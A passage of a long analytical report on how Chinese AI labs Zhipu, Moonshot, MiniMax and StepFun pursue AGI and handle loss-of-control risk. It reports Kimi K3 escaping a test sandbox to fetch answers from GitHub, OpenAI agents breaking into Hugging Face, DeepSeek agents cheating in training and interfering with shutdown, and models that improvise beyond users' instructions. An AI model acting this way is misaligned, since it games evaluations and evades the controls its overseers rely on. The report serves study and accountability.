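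People would check less and less of the work along the way. "Self-iteration" may mean only that an agent corrects its own code, or it may mean that the agent improves itself. A model at the core of an operating system would already hold many of the permissions that an agent would otherwise have to take without authorisation. Zhipu's outlook for 2026 treats this growing autonomy as a source of revenue. It gives a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the upper limit of a model's intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens customers use (the fragments of text they pay for). The outlook doesn't discuss how to stop such agents if they went wrong.

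### AGI and its risks in the prospectus

Zhipu's share sale valued the company at about $6.7 billion. Caixin Global (2025) reported that about 70% of the proceeds would pay for research on general-purpose models from 2026 to 2028. That is roughly HK$2.9 billion, less than Zhipu spent on research in 2025 alone. The rest would go in equal parts to the platform through which it sells its models, to partnerships and investments, and to working capital. Safety is not one of the four spending categories, although Zhipu could pay for safety work out of the research money.

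The prospectus has a risk factor about AGI, which covers the risk to shareholders that Zhipu fails to build it. Zhipu says it shares the industry's belief that research will eventually produce AGI, but warns that the necessary breakthroughs may prove unattainable however hard anyone tries, in which case it might not earn back what it has spent. It also says it can't guarantee reaching the self-perception and consciousness stages.

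The risk factors about Zhipu's research, products and operations do not include loss of control. The closest is a warning about flaws in AI or misuse of it, whether intended or accidental. It lists harms including bias, privacy lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, but doesn't mention a model that resists shutdown, copies itself or acts outside human oversight.

Companies usually list remote and even trivial risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Zhipu's covers bird flu, typhoons and possible fines of 1,000 to 10,000 yuan for each of 14 unregistered office leases. Its directors and their advisers evidently didn't think they needed to mention loss of control as well. Official guidance had covered the subject for more than a year, so it wasn't taboo. Anthropic told its own prospective investors about "existential" dangers.

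The omission is fairly good evidence that Zhipu didn't see loss of control as a business risk in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about what Tang or Zhang Peng believes, because a prospectus deals with harm to shareholders, and lawyers write much of it. The lawyers may also have copied the usual list of risks from other technology companies.

### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

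OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered the 2026 survey. The Future of Life Institute used the survey along with public evidence up to 3 June.

| Subject | Zhipu's answer |
|---|---|
| Plan for keeping AGI controllable | Yes, but only inside the company |
| Published safety framework | None |
| Independent testing of its best model before release | None commissioned |
| Technical safety team | A "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff |
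| Duty to report a model that exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk | Yes, to a regulator, even if it never releases the model |
| Emergency response | All five measures that the survey listed |
| Whistleblowing policy | No change since the previous year |

The answer about the framework settles a disagreement between earlier sources, one of which had recorded Zhipu's framework as published in 2025.

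When asked why it keeps its AGI plan private, Zhipu said that the field is developing rapidly and the solutions are still very uncertain. Uncertainty is a poor reason for secrecy, because uncertain plans benefit most from outside criticism. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their thinking on the same problem and revised it several times. Zhipu may have a better reason that it didn't give, which is that shareholders or regulators could hold it to anything it publishes now that it is a listed company.

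The emergency measures are more concrete. Zhipu says it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and can quickly restrict what a model does, such as by cutting off its web browsing. It says it tested both abilities in the past year and held at least one full live drill. It has a written emergency plan, with a named commander and a round-the-clock rota, and contacts at government agencies it can reach at any hour. If all this is true, Zhipu has prepared for a model misbehaving in use, which is more than a company would need to do to filter political content.

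But these measures work best on models that Zhipu runs itself, and nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. Zhipu could ask these customers to switch off or replace a faulty model, and some contracts may let Zhipu switch it off or replace it directly, but it can't recall its open-weight models.

Zhipu's apparent answers about internal use are more relevant to recursive self-improvement. According to them, Zhipu has formal rules for using new models inside the company, though these are less strict than its rules for release. The internal rules cover hacking, AI research, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and a model's awareness of its own situation. Zhipu also reportedly keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and searches them for signs that a model has unexpectedly tried to act in the real world. DeepSeek's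 December policy, by comparison, sets its tiers only for release.

Zhipu apparently also tested how dangerous its model could become with further training. In this kind of test, developers deliberately train a copy to be good at something harmful, as an ill-intentioned user of an open-weight model might. Zhipu seems to have done this only for deception and autonomy, which bear directly on loss of control. OpenAI told the institute that it had not run such a test on GPT-5.5, but it doesn't release that model's weights. Zhipu's answer did not include the results, which would have made it much more useful.

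Zhipu also agreed that people should be able to read and understand a model's reasoning, and that developers should be careful about training a model to stop expressing unwanted thoughts, since it may learn to hide them instead. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI care about both principles, because a model's written reasoning is one of the few places where a bad intention might show. Zhipu did not endorse a third principle, that companies should disclose how they train this reasoning.

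The Safety Center does narrower work than these answers suggest. In the survey, companies were asked to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and Zhipu listed only immediate work, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. Zhipu had 657 research and development staff in mid-2025, so a team of ten would be about 1.5% of them. Researchers elsewhere in the company may also work on alignment, and the institute's reviewers credit Zhipu with some safety research built into its products.

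Zhipu's statements and actions on risk are harder to trust because of the lack of outside testing and the weak whistleblowing arrangements. The reviewers found no clear channel for staff to report safety problems. If a company keeps its control plan private, its employees may be the only people who can tell whether it follows the plan. The rule about telling a regulator is also hard for outsiders to check, because Zhipu hasn't said publicly what level of risk it considers unacceptable.

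### The charge of "complete passivity"

The institute's reviewers told Zhipu to stop deferring to regulation and start doing safety research on its own initiative. They argued that relying entirely on government guidance for highly advanced AI amounts to "complete passivity". They thought the company's rating mostly reflected China's regulations rather than the company's own leadership.

They reason that a regulator depends on developers to find out what a new model can do and how to make it safe, so a developer that waits for instructions may be waiting for rules that nobody yet knows how to write. Since China's guidance on loss of control is voluntary, a lab could comply with every binding rule and still not know how to control an AGI.

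The best reply is that governments should make decisions about catastrophic risk. A state can bind every lab at once, so careful labs don't lose out to reckless ones. A company can rewrite its own rules when they start to hurt its business. The institute itself reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Zhipu has never made a detailed promise of that kind. The Chinese government can already stop a company from launching a model, and if a lab expects the state to take charge in an emergency, it makes sense for the lab to keep officials informed. Zhipu says it must report a model that exceeds its limit, while OpenAI told the institute it has no written policy requiring it to notify anyone.

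This is a good argument for obeying and helping the state, but a lab should still do its own research. Officials can't require labs to use a technique for controlling AGI that nobody has invented, and Zhipu is one of the few companies in China with the models and staff to look for one. The government also hasn't told Zhipu to keep its plans private.

"Complete passivity" is too strong a description of Zhipu's conduct, though. The reviewers used the same wording for Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which had answered the survey. It also fits poorly with the reviewers' praise for Zhipu's emergency preparations and precautions over internal use. The criticism is fairer if it applies only to long-term strategy, since an emergency drill doesn't solve the problem of aligning a system more intelligent than its makers.

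### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu took its best-known precaution after the survey. On 14 August 2026 it launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws and wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. The model launched on Zhipu's own servers, where the company can filter requests and block customers.

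Two months earlier, Zhipu had taken a very different line. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. Zhipu then released GLM-5.2 with fully open weights, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes how the company built the launch around the suspension. Zhipu promoted certainty of supply, since nobody can remotely switch off a model that customers have downloaded to their own machines. A business that fears losing access to its AI might well pay for that, but someone worried about loss of control would see it as a danger.

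Zhipu deliberately developed the hacking ability that worried it in August. According to TechNode (2026), the GLM-5.3 update focused on cybersecurity, coding and long tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu achieved the improvement entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* suggests that such training may produce offensive abilities faster than people expect.

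The delay could achieve only a limited amount because GLM-5.2's weights were already public. A well-funded group could start from the same model and try to train it to hack. That would take skill, data and a lot of computing power, and most criminals would find it easier to wait out the two-week delay. The delay did give Zhipu time to find weaknesses in its safeguards while it could still fix them.

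It is unclear how much Zhipu sacrificed by delaying the release of the weights. It had just advertised unrestricted access, so it risked annoying developers by making them wait. Zhipu had told shareholders in March that demand exceeded its computing supply, but that shortage doesn't explain the delay, because publishing the weights would have let other companies run the model and take some of the load. But the delay also helped Zhipu, because anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 during those two weeks had to get it from Zhipu, and a warning that a model is almost too good at hacking is flattering publicity.

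Zhipu also announced the release date for the weights before it had finished its tests, so the delay looks more like a step in a schedule than a decision that depended on the results. The delay would be stronger evidence of concern if Zhipu had said which findings would lead it to keep the weights private.

The delay therefore counts as a small sacrifice to prevent misuse. It is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control, although the two risks overlap here. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July needed hacking skills, and a model that is better at exploiting security flaws could escape from a sandbox more easily. But Zhipu reportedly waited because of what attackers might do with GLM-5.3, and it isn't known to have tested whether the model would try to escape by itself.

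### Different audiences for ambition and safety

Zhipu has tended to explain its ambitions to Chinese audiences and its safety measures to foreign ones. Zhang Fan described the five levels at a Chinese conference, Tang set the goals for 2026 in a letter to staff, and Zhang Peng discussed the bottlenecks with a Chinese investment site. The company gave its fullest answers about controlling AI to an American non-profit, and it promised in Seoul to stop work on any model whose risks it couldn't reduce. Tang is a professor at Tsinghua, so the Tsinghua commentary that credits him with discussing safety evaluation is a colleague's assessment.

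Zhipu has commercial reasons to look responsible abroad. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. It earned about a tenth of its revenue overseas in the first half of that year, and it wants to sell national AI systems to foreign governments. Those customers will care whether they can trust a Chinese supplier.

These motives can't explain everything. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments eight months before the blacklisting. Answering the institute's survey also did little for its reputation, since it received a D-minus and finished barely ahead of Alibaba, which hadn't answered. A company interested only in appearances might have stopped replying. Some people at Zhipu probably take loss of control seriously and have enough support from management to prepare for emergencies and talk to outsiders, but they haven't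 had enough influence to get the company's plans published.

In mid-2026 Zhipu looked clearly more engaged with risk than DeepSeek, but it no longer did by December, when DeepSeek had paid for an independent assessment that it couldn't veto and had published conditions for withholding its weights. Zhipu told the institute that it already had a plan for controlling AGI, a limit for unacceptable risk and written emergency procedures, so it could produce much of a safety framework by publishing what it says it has.

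## Moonshot AI: its AGI plan and what it has said and done about risk

Moonshot AI signed neither of the main safety pledges, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, is better known for his plans to build AGI than for any view of its dangers. In August 2026 an American security firm reported that the company's Kimi K3 model had escaped a test environment to look up answers. Two months later Moonshot deliberately weakened its next model's hacking skills before releasing the weights, which was a bigger sacrifice than Zhipu's two-week delay.

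### A goal with no finish line

Yang set out his early plan in an interview published in February 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates. He described Moonshot as combining OpenAI's idealism about technology with the business philosophy of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In a later interview, summarised in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, he said AGI has no finish line. Zhipu, by contrast, divides the route to AGI into five levels.

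Yang's view that AGI is a direction rather than a fixed point is reasonable, since AI already beats people at some tasks and fails at others, and no single test would show that it had reached AGI. But this view makes some safety promises harder to write. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI, which means little if there is no fixed point to come close to. A lab that holds Yang's view could still set limits on particular abilities, such as hacking or self-copying.

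Yang's route to AGI starts with scaling, which means improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had about a trillion parameters, and K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. Good text is running short, so Moonshot also tries to get its models to learn more from each piece of it. Moonshot says in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes to the model's design and training made scaling about two and a half times as efficient as it was for K2.

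Yang also bet early on long memory. The first Kimi assistant, launched in October 2023, could take in 200,000 characters at once. According to the translated post *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he thinks a user's history with a model is the best way to personalise it, and that retraining models for particular uses should eventually disappear. This approach partly resembles the continual learning that DeepSeek's founder wants, and makes testing before release less reliable for the same reason.

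Since 2025 Moonshot has put more emphasis on agents. Yang regards reasoning and acting as separate abilities, citing Anthropic's Claude, which he considered a weaker reasoner than some rivals but one of the best agents. K2's technical report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), presents letting agents try things and learn from the results as a way for them to acquire "superhuman capabilities", because a model that only imitates text is limited by what people have written.

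### How much of the training AI already does

Moonshot used AI for several tasks in training K2, including rewriting text. When the researchers trained an early version of K2 on the same encyclopaedia-style text ten times, it answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly. When they instead had a model rewrite the text in ten different ways and trained on each version once, the score was 28.9%.

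AI had an even larger part in teaching K2 to use tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. It then generated thousands of agents and set them tasks, with other models playing the users and simulating the tools. A model judged each attempt, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones as training data. For open-ended work such as creative writing, K2 compared its own answers and picked the better ones. Moonshot kept updating this self-grading with results from tasks that have checkable answers, to help keep it accurate.

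People still designed the process, wrote some of the grading criteria and chose the starting material. But a model that grades itself could miss a fault that affects both its answers and its judgement. The K2 team tried to address a more ordinary version of this problem by adding criteria intended to prevent reward hacking and a check for cases in which the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Both measures improve the product and are also small-scale alignment work.

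By 2026 AI was also helping with the engineering. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. Kernel work suits AI because it is easy to measure whether a new program is faster and gives the right answer, but automating it falls well short of full recursive self-improvement.

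Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for K3, also reports how well K3 trains other models. On PostTrainBench, which tests this skill, K3 scored 36.6, behind Claude Fable 5 (41.4) but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (34.6). The card lists the result under "Coding", as another of the model's strengths. OpenAI and Anthropic also advertise such abilities, but their safety frameworks treat AI that can do AI research as a potential danger.

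### What Yang has said about danger

Yang's views on the danger of AGI are harder to establish than his plans for building it. The February 2024 interview seems to have been mostly about other things. ChinaTalk's summary of its main points covers competition with OpenAI, the pursuit of AGI, data, personalised models, leadership and the global future of technology, but a summary could easily omit a remark about safety. Yang has also given long interviews in Chinese that English-language coverage reports only in part, and he gave a keynote at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. He may have discussed the danger on any of these occasions, so it would be a mistake to describe him as silent about it in the way that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng was with his investors.

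### What Moonshot has published about safety

| Model | Released | Published material on safety | Closest it comes to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Safety training and attack tests | "Excessive agency", one of dozens of test categories |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No safety section in the launch announcement | A warning about "excessive proactiveness" |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Hacking scores with and without certain training data | Hacking skill, which could help a model escape |

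K2's report describes its safety training in half a page. People wrote an initial set of dangerous requests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then disguised these requests as role-play, fiction or academic discussion. K2 responded, and a third model judged whether the disguise had worked.

A short section later in the report compares how K2, two DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen3 respond to hostile prompts. The team generated the prompts automatically with Promptfoo, an open-source tool. Their subjects ranged from insults and copyright violations to cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. For each combination of subject and method of attack, the team tried only three prompts, or six if it could test in both English and Chinese, so the results for any one combination are rough.

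"Excessive agency" usually means that an AI system does more than it has permission to do, which is part of the control problem. The report lists it under misinformation, next to hallucination and endorsing a competitor. Almost all the other tests concern what K2 will write for a person with bad intentions. The tests don't cover whether K2 would copy itself to another machine, resist shutdown or behave differently when watched.

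Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 is long and detailed, with examples that include a chip the model designed in 48 hours, but it contains nothing about testing for dangerous abilities. The most relevant passage is in the list of limitations, where Moonshot warns that K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a minor obstacle or an unclear request, because it was trained to persist with long, difficult tasks. Moonshot advises developers who need an agent to stay within certain limits to state them in its instructions.

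This is an honest warning about a fault that matters for control, but it leaves customers to do much of the work of restraining the model. The advice may work fairly well, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash interfered with shutdown much less often once its instructions said shutdown was allowed. But a developer has to think of the right instruction beforehand, and an improvising agent causes the most trouble in situations nobody expected.

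K3 also has a 47-page technical report. Its abstract, in *Kimi K3* (2026), covers the model's design, training and performance and doesn't mention safety, but abstracts leave out most of what a report contains. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, include an evaluation of the model's hacking ability among its results but don't make clear whether Moonshot ran it. The model card's table has dozens of scores for reasoning, coding, office work and vision, and none for safety.

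A footnote to that table shows how caution can lower a model's score. Moonshot's own coding test has 80 tasks, some related to security. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to a fallback, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Moonshot disclosed this so readers could compare the scores fairly, but gave no refusal figure for K3.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, reported on 23 July 2026 that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into.

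Moonshot released K3's weights four days later, as planned. The decision was defensible because K3 was far behind the best closed models at hacking. In a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models achieved this in about half of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did. But K3 was better at hacking than Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at it, so the release made a more capable hacking model available for anyone to download.

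### The sandbox test of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, Frontier Security, an American start-up, said that K3 had got out of a sandbox during a test of its hacking skills. The model examined its surroundings, found that it could reach some outside websites, and used the connection to find the answers to its task on public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. It didn't attack anyone.

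Reports differ on who ran the test. 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) says that Frontier Security ran it, using the default sandbox in Inspect, a free testing tool that the UK institute publishes. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) refers to a "British government" testing environment, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) says that the institute developed it, so a reader could conclude that K3 had escaped from a government laboratory. The institute's own study of K3, two weeks earlier, was separate.

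Frontier Security said it had found a flaw in the sandbox. A spokesperson for the institute told *Wired* that the company's claims were inaccurate and irresponsible, because users have to configure Inspect for their own needs and the institute publishes detailed guidance on how to do so. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute as being about both the model's guardrails and how the sandbox was set up.

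Both could be at fault. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a weakness but argued that K3's use of it showed the model lacked guardrails that other advanced models usually have. His second claim is doubtful. According to 量子位, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all done something similar shortly before K3 did, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved considerably worse.

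The test shows that K3 may look for a way around a barrier that keeps it from a good score, but one badly configured test can't show how often it would do this or whether it is more likely to than its rivals. Moonshot had partly predicted this behavior in July, when it warned that the model might improvise. The answers were free to read online, so K3 had little reason to do anything more drastic, and nobody knows what it would have done if they had been behind a password.

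Moonshot's response to Frontier Security, if it made one, has had little coverage. A detailed public account would have been useful, especially one saying whether Moonshot had seen similar behaviour in training. DeepSeek gave such an account of its own agents the following month. Moonshot runs more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time to train its models on software tasks, so it is well placed to know how often the models look for ways to escape.

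### Cutting hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the simulated environments it practised in. The company said it didn't want to publish open weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

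Moonshot tested the effect of the removal by comparing the model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
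| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model fails about twice as many tasks as the uncut version would have, but it is still far better at hacking than K3. Training had raised the score by 57 points, and the removal lowered it by fewer than ten. Most of the improvement probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model skilled enough to repair complicated software can often work out how to attack it.

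Moonshot was satisfied with 81% because it was comparing K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek's rival model, which was already available to download. K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than that model if it had stayed at 90.5%, but at 81% it is worse. DeepSeek later adopted a similar comparison in its December policy. The comparison makes some sense for misuse, but if every lab measures itself against the strongest open model, one careless release raises the limit for all of them.

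The removal counts as a sacrifice because Moonshot had a better-performing model and chose to release a weaker one. Security companies and software developers pay for the ability to find flaws, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check their own code. Moonshot also gave up a chance to claim the best hacking score of any open model, at a time when such scores attract attention. The removal applies to every copy of K3.1 Pro, unlike Zhipu's delay, which left GLM-5.3's abilities intact.

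The disadvantage was still modest. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most customers would therefore have had little reason to notice what was missing.

Moonshot also had reasons to act other than conscience. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, describes the decision in the context of growing fear of AI-powered attacks. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and the British and American testers had publicly criticised K3's safeguards. In mid-October China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and to restrict exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. A Chinese lab that publishes a powerful hacking model for anyone to download might well worry about such rules.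 But Moonshot had to remove the material before or during training, so the proposal probably came too late to prompt the decision, unless officials had warned the company in advance.

Whatever the motive, the measure was aimed at misuse. It leaves people with bad intentions a less capable tool, but it doesn't make the model more likely to stay within limits. K3 got its answers in August without a sophisticated attack, so a version with weaker hacking skills could have done the same. Weaker skills may help a little with loss of control, since they would make a well-built sandbox harder to escape. Work aimed directly at loss of control would train the model to stop at a boundary it could get past, and test whether it does.

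Removing training data is harder to undo than filters and trained refusals, which people who download the weights can bypass or remove. To add the missing knowledge, an attacker would have to gather suitable examples and retrain a model with nearly three trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips just to run K3, so most individual criminals could not do this, though governments and well-funded gangs could.

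They may not need to, since the released model already solves four-fifths of the tasks. DeepSeek's model is slightly stronger by Moonshot's figures, and an attacker can download it instead.

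## MiniMax and StepFun: their AGI plans and what they have said about risk

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, speaks confidently about AGI, and in his best-known remarks he warns that a single company or country might own it. MiniMax has also warned investors that advanced AI could deceive people or pursue the wrong goals, though only in the middle of a long list of legal warnings. StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, is known for his staged roadmap to AGI. In July 2025, his co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the plainest warning from anyone at StepFun.

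### Yan Junjie on who should have AGI

In the summary of its listing document, MiniMax describes its goal as AI that performs "the full range of human intellectual tasks", which describes AGI without using the term. *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from Davis Polk, a law firm that advised on the share sale, does use the term "AGI".

Yan said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AGI was bound to arrive, according to TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025). In the transcript MiniMax (2025) published, he said AGI must serve "the many, not the few". He didn't expect anyone to monopolise AI, because companies train their models for different purposes, many applications combine several specialised models, and open models are catching up with closed ones.

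Yan used the word "alignment" for the first of these points, meaning that one company may want a reliable model and another an imaginative one. Alignment researchers mostly worry about what happens after a company makes that choice, since a model trained to be reliable may only have learned to look reliable to whoever grades it. Yan's speech didn't discuss that problem or any danger from AI.

The omission is more noticeable because Yan spoke right after Geoffrey Hinton. According to Zhang (2025), Hinton warned that AI agents could start to seek control and that traditional safeguards might then fail. Yan talked about how AI had made marketing videos quicker and cheaper to produce. He had presumably prepared his speech in advance, and speakers at such events rarely answer one another, so the omission is only slight evidence that he disagreed with Hinton.

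Yan described partial recursive self-improvement, a theme that leads naturally to loss of control, but he presented it entirely as good news. He said that people can learn and work only so fast, that AI has no such limit, and that MiniMax's models help the company build better ones. AI already supported or generated over 70% of the company's code and 90% of its data analysis, and he saw no ceiling to its progress.

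In November 2026, in his first podcast interview in English, Yan said that MiniMax would keep its models open until it achieves AGI, and that AGI should belong to everyone and not to any one company, country or organisation (杨, 2026, *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI*). 杨's account doesn't mention loss of control, but it is only a few paragraphs long. The subject also may not have come up, because the host worked for Scottish Mortgage, a British fund that had bought shares in MiniMax's listing, and investors tend to ask about costs and competitors.

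Yan's promise is broader than DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, which lets the company withhold a model that is too dangerous. Yan's "until" may mean that MiniMax will stop giving models away once they reach AGI, or only that it won't change course before then. Either way, MiniMax would publish the weights of every model just short of AGI.

Yan's position is a reasonable answer to the fear that a few people will control a very powerful technology. It could also help with loss of control, because a world with many different AI systems might be harder for any one of them to dominate. Yan didn't make that argument, though, and it is weaker if many of the systems are copies of the same model, because they could all share the same fault.

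### Low costs as the way to AGI

MiniMax's plan depends on making its models cheap to run. Yan says the company's name summarises this plan, with "Mini" referring to the cost of running a model and "Max" to its intelligence. On the same podcast, he said that chips are always a constraint for a Chinese AI company, and that lower running costs let MiniMax do more training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from repeated attempts at a task, halving the cost of each attempt allows twice as many for the same money. Yan thinks MiniMax might eventually have the world's largest reinforcement learning system. In Shanghai on 6 December, he called efficiency a precondition for advancing towards the frontier of intelligence, as reported in 证券时报's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026).

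MiniMax also trains its own speech, video and music models, hoping that combining them with language will bring AGI sooner. 范 (2026), in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*, doubts that this has put MiniMax ahead and considers low prices its main attraction.

The plan matters for control because it expands the stage of training in which DeepSeek's agents learned to cheat, and MiniMax's agents could well learn to cheat too. Low running costs also make it practical to leave agents working alone for long periods. MiniMax says its M2.5 model, released in February 2026, can run continuously for an hour for one dollar.

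MiniMax released the language model M3 in June 2026. It can operate a desktop computer, and MiniMax's launch announcement compared it with American models at coding, reading documents and working as an agent. MiniMax's model card describes a new method that cuts the computation for each token to a twentieth of M2's when the model handles a million tokens at once. These measurements of ability and efficiency don't show whether M3 would stop when told to, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

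Other developers can already change M3 as they like. 范 reports that in September 2026 HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, released an Arabic model it had made by training M3 further. Such changes may undo any safety training in the original.

### What MiniMax told investors

MiniMax warned investors about many risks before its listing in January 2026. Most were risks to the company, but some also concerned harm to other people.

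| Risk | Harm to MiniMax | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery | Damages of up to $75 million, and a possible court order | Unlicensed use of the studios' characters |
| Removal of its companion app, Talkie, from app stores | Fewer downloads, as in early 2025 | None described |
| Users' emotional dependence on AI products | Lawsuits and restrictions on the apps | Self-harm or suicide, with minors especially vulnerable |
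| Fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks using AI | Bad publicity and lower demand | Deception, theft and loss of privacy |
| AI that deceives or pursues the wrong goals | Lost trust and closer attention from regulators | Unspecified harmful outcomes |

MiniMax came closest to discussing loss of control in the last risk it listed. It told investors that, as models become more complex, they may behave in unintended ways and pursue goals that conflict with those of users or society. It said they might also develop unanticipated abilities, such as strategic planning or deception, and that competition could make these dangers worse. Someone who understood the argument for worrying about AGI evidently contributed to the text, though it didn't describe a model that copies itself or resists shutdown.

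This is a clearer warning than Zhipu gave when it went public the same week, because Zhipu didn't say that a model might deceive people or develop its own goals.

Like Zhipu's omission, the warning is weak evidence of what the founder believes, because lawyers draft much of a prospectus. MiniMax's advisers included an American firm, which would have known how American technology companies describe AI risks. The warning shows that MiniMax knew about the problem, but not that anyone was working on it.

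### What MiniMax counts as safety

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which the board approved three months after the listing, is better evidence of the company's priorities. Its sustainability report lists 24 issues that MiniMax considers to have a substantial effect on its long-term business. They range from waste management to intellectual property, and none is alignment or loss of control. "Product responsibility" is on the list, but MiniMax describes product safety as work on content, algorithms, data protection and ethics reviews. Its measures are mainly meant to stop models from producing improper or manipulative content and users from breaking the rules.

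The list partly reflects what the Hong Kong stock exchange asks companies to report. MiniMax also assessed the effects of climate change on its business more than ten years ahead, because the guidelines it followed call for long-term analysis. No guideline called for an analysis of what AGI might do over the same period, and MiniMax didn't include one, although it expects to help build AGI.

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and MiniMax published one for M3. AIAL's *Minimax M3* (2026), an evaluation of that summary, gave it an overall score of 87 out of 100 for transparency. MiniMax can therefore produce a fairly good public document when the law requires one, which makes the absence of the safety framework it promised in Seoul harder to excuse.

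MiniMax's annual report describes a whistleblowing policy that could help with loss of control, although the company didn't design it for that. Staff can report problems anonymously, and MiniMax promises to protect them from retaliation and recognises their right to go to outside regulators. The policy mostly covers financial and legal misconduct, but an engineer who thought a model was unsafe could probably use it too. Reviewers could not find an equivalent policy at Zhipu.

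### StepFun's roadmap

In 2024, Jiang described a route to AGI that starts with separate models for text, images and sound. A lab then combines them in a multimodal model, and after that builds a single model that can both understand and generate all three. The next step is a world model, followed by AGI. Jiang considers multimodal models essential because people learn about the world through more than text. DeepSeek's founder, by contrast, wants to solve continual learning first and leave the physical world until last.

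Jiang has also divided the development of AI into three stages according to how it learns:

1. Simulating the world, in which a model learns by imitating data.
2. Exploring the world, in which it solves problems by trying things and learning from the results.
3. Generalising about the world, in which it discovers laws that people haven't found.

Agents belong mainly to the second stage. Jiang thinks that to be useful, they must be able to perceive their surroundings through several kinds of data and reason through a problem before acting.

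Control becomes harder at each stage. People can, at least in principle, inspect the data that a model imitates. They are less able to predict what an exploring agent will try, and they may be unable to check a discovery that no human has made. Jiang's roadmap describes what AI will be able to do at each stage but includes no step for making sure that people can still direct it.

StepFun is a private company, so it hasn't had to publish anything like MiniMax's annual report, and it signed neither of the main safety pledges. It isn't known for alignment research, and outsiders can't tell how many of its staff, if any, work on loss of control. Zhu's signature on the Shanghai Consensus is therefore unusually important, because it shows that at least one StepFun founder was willing to warn publicly about loss of control. It's unclear whether he has persuaded Jiang or changed anything StepFun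 does.

### Too few staff, or too little belief

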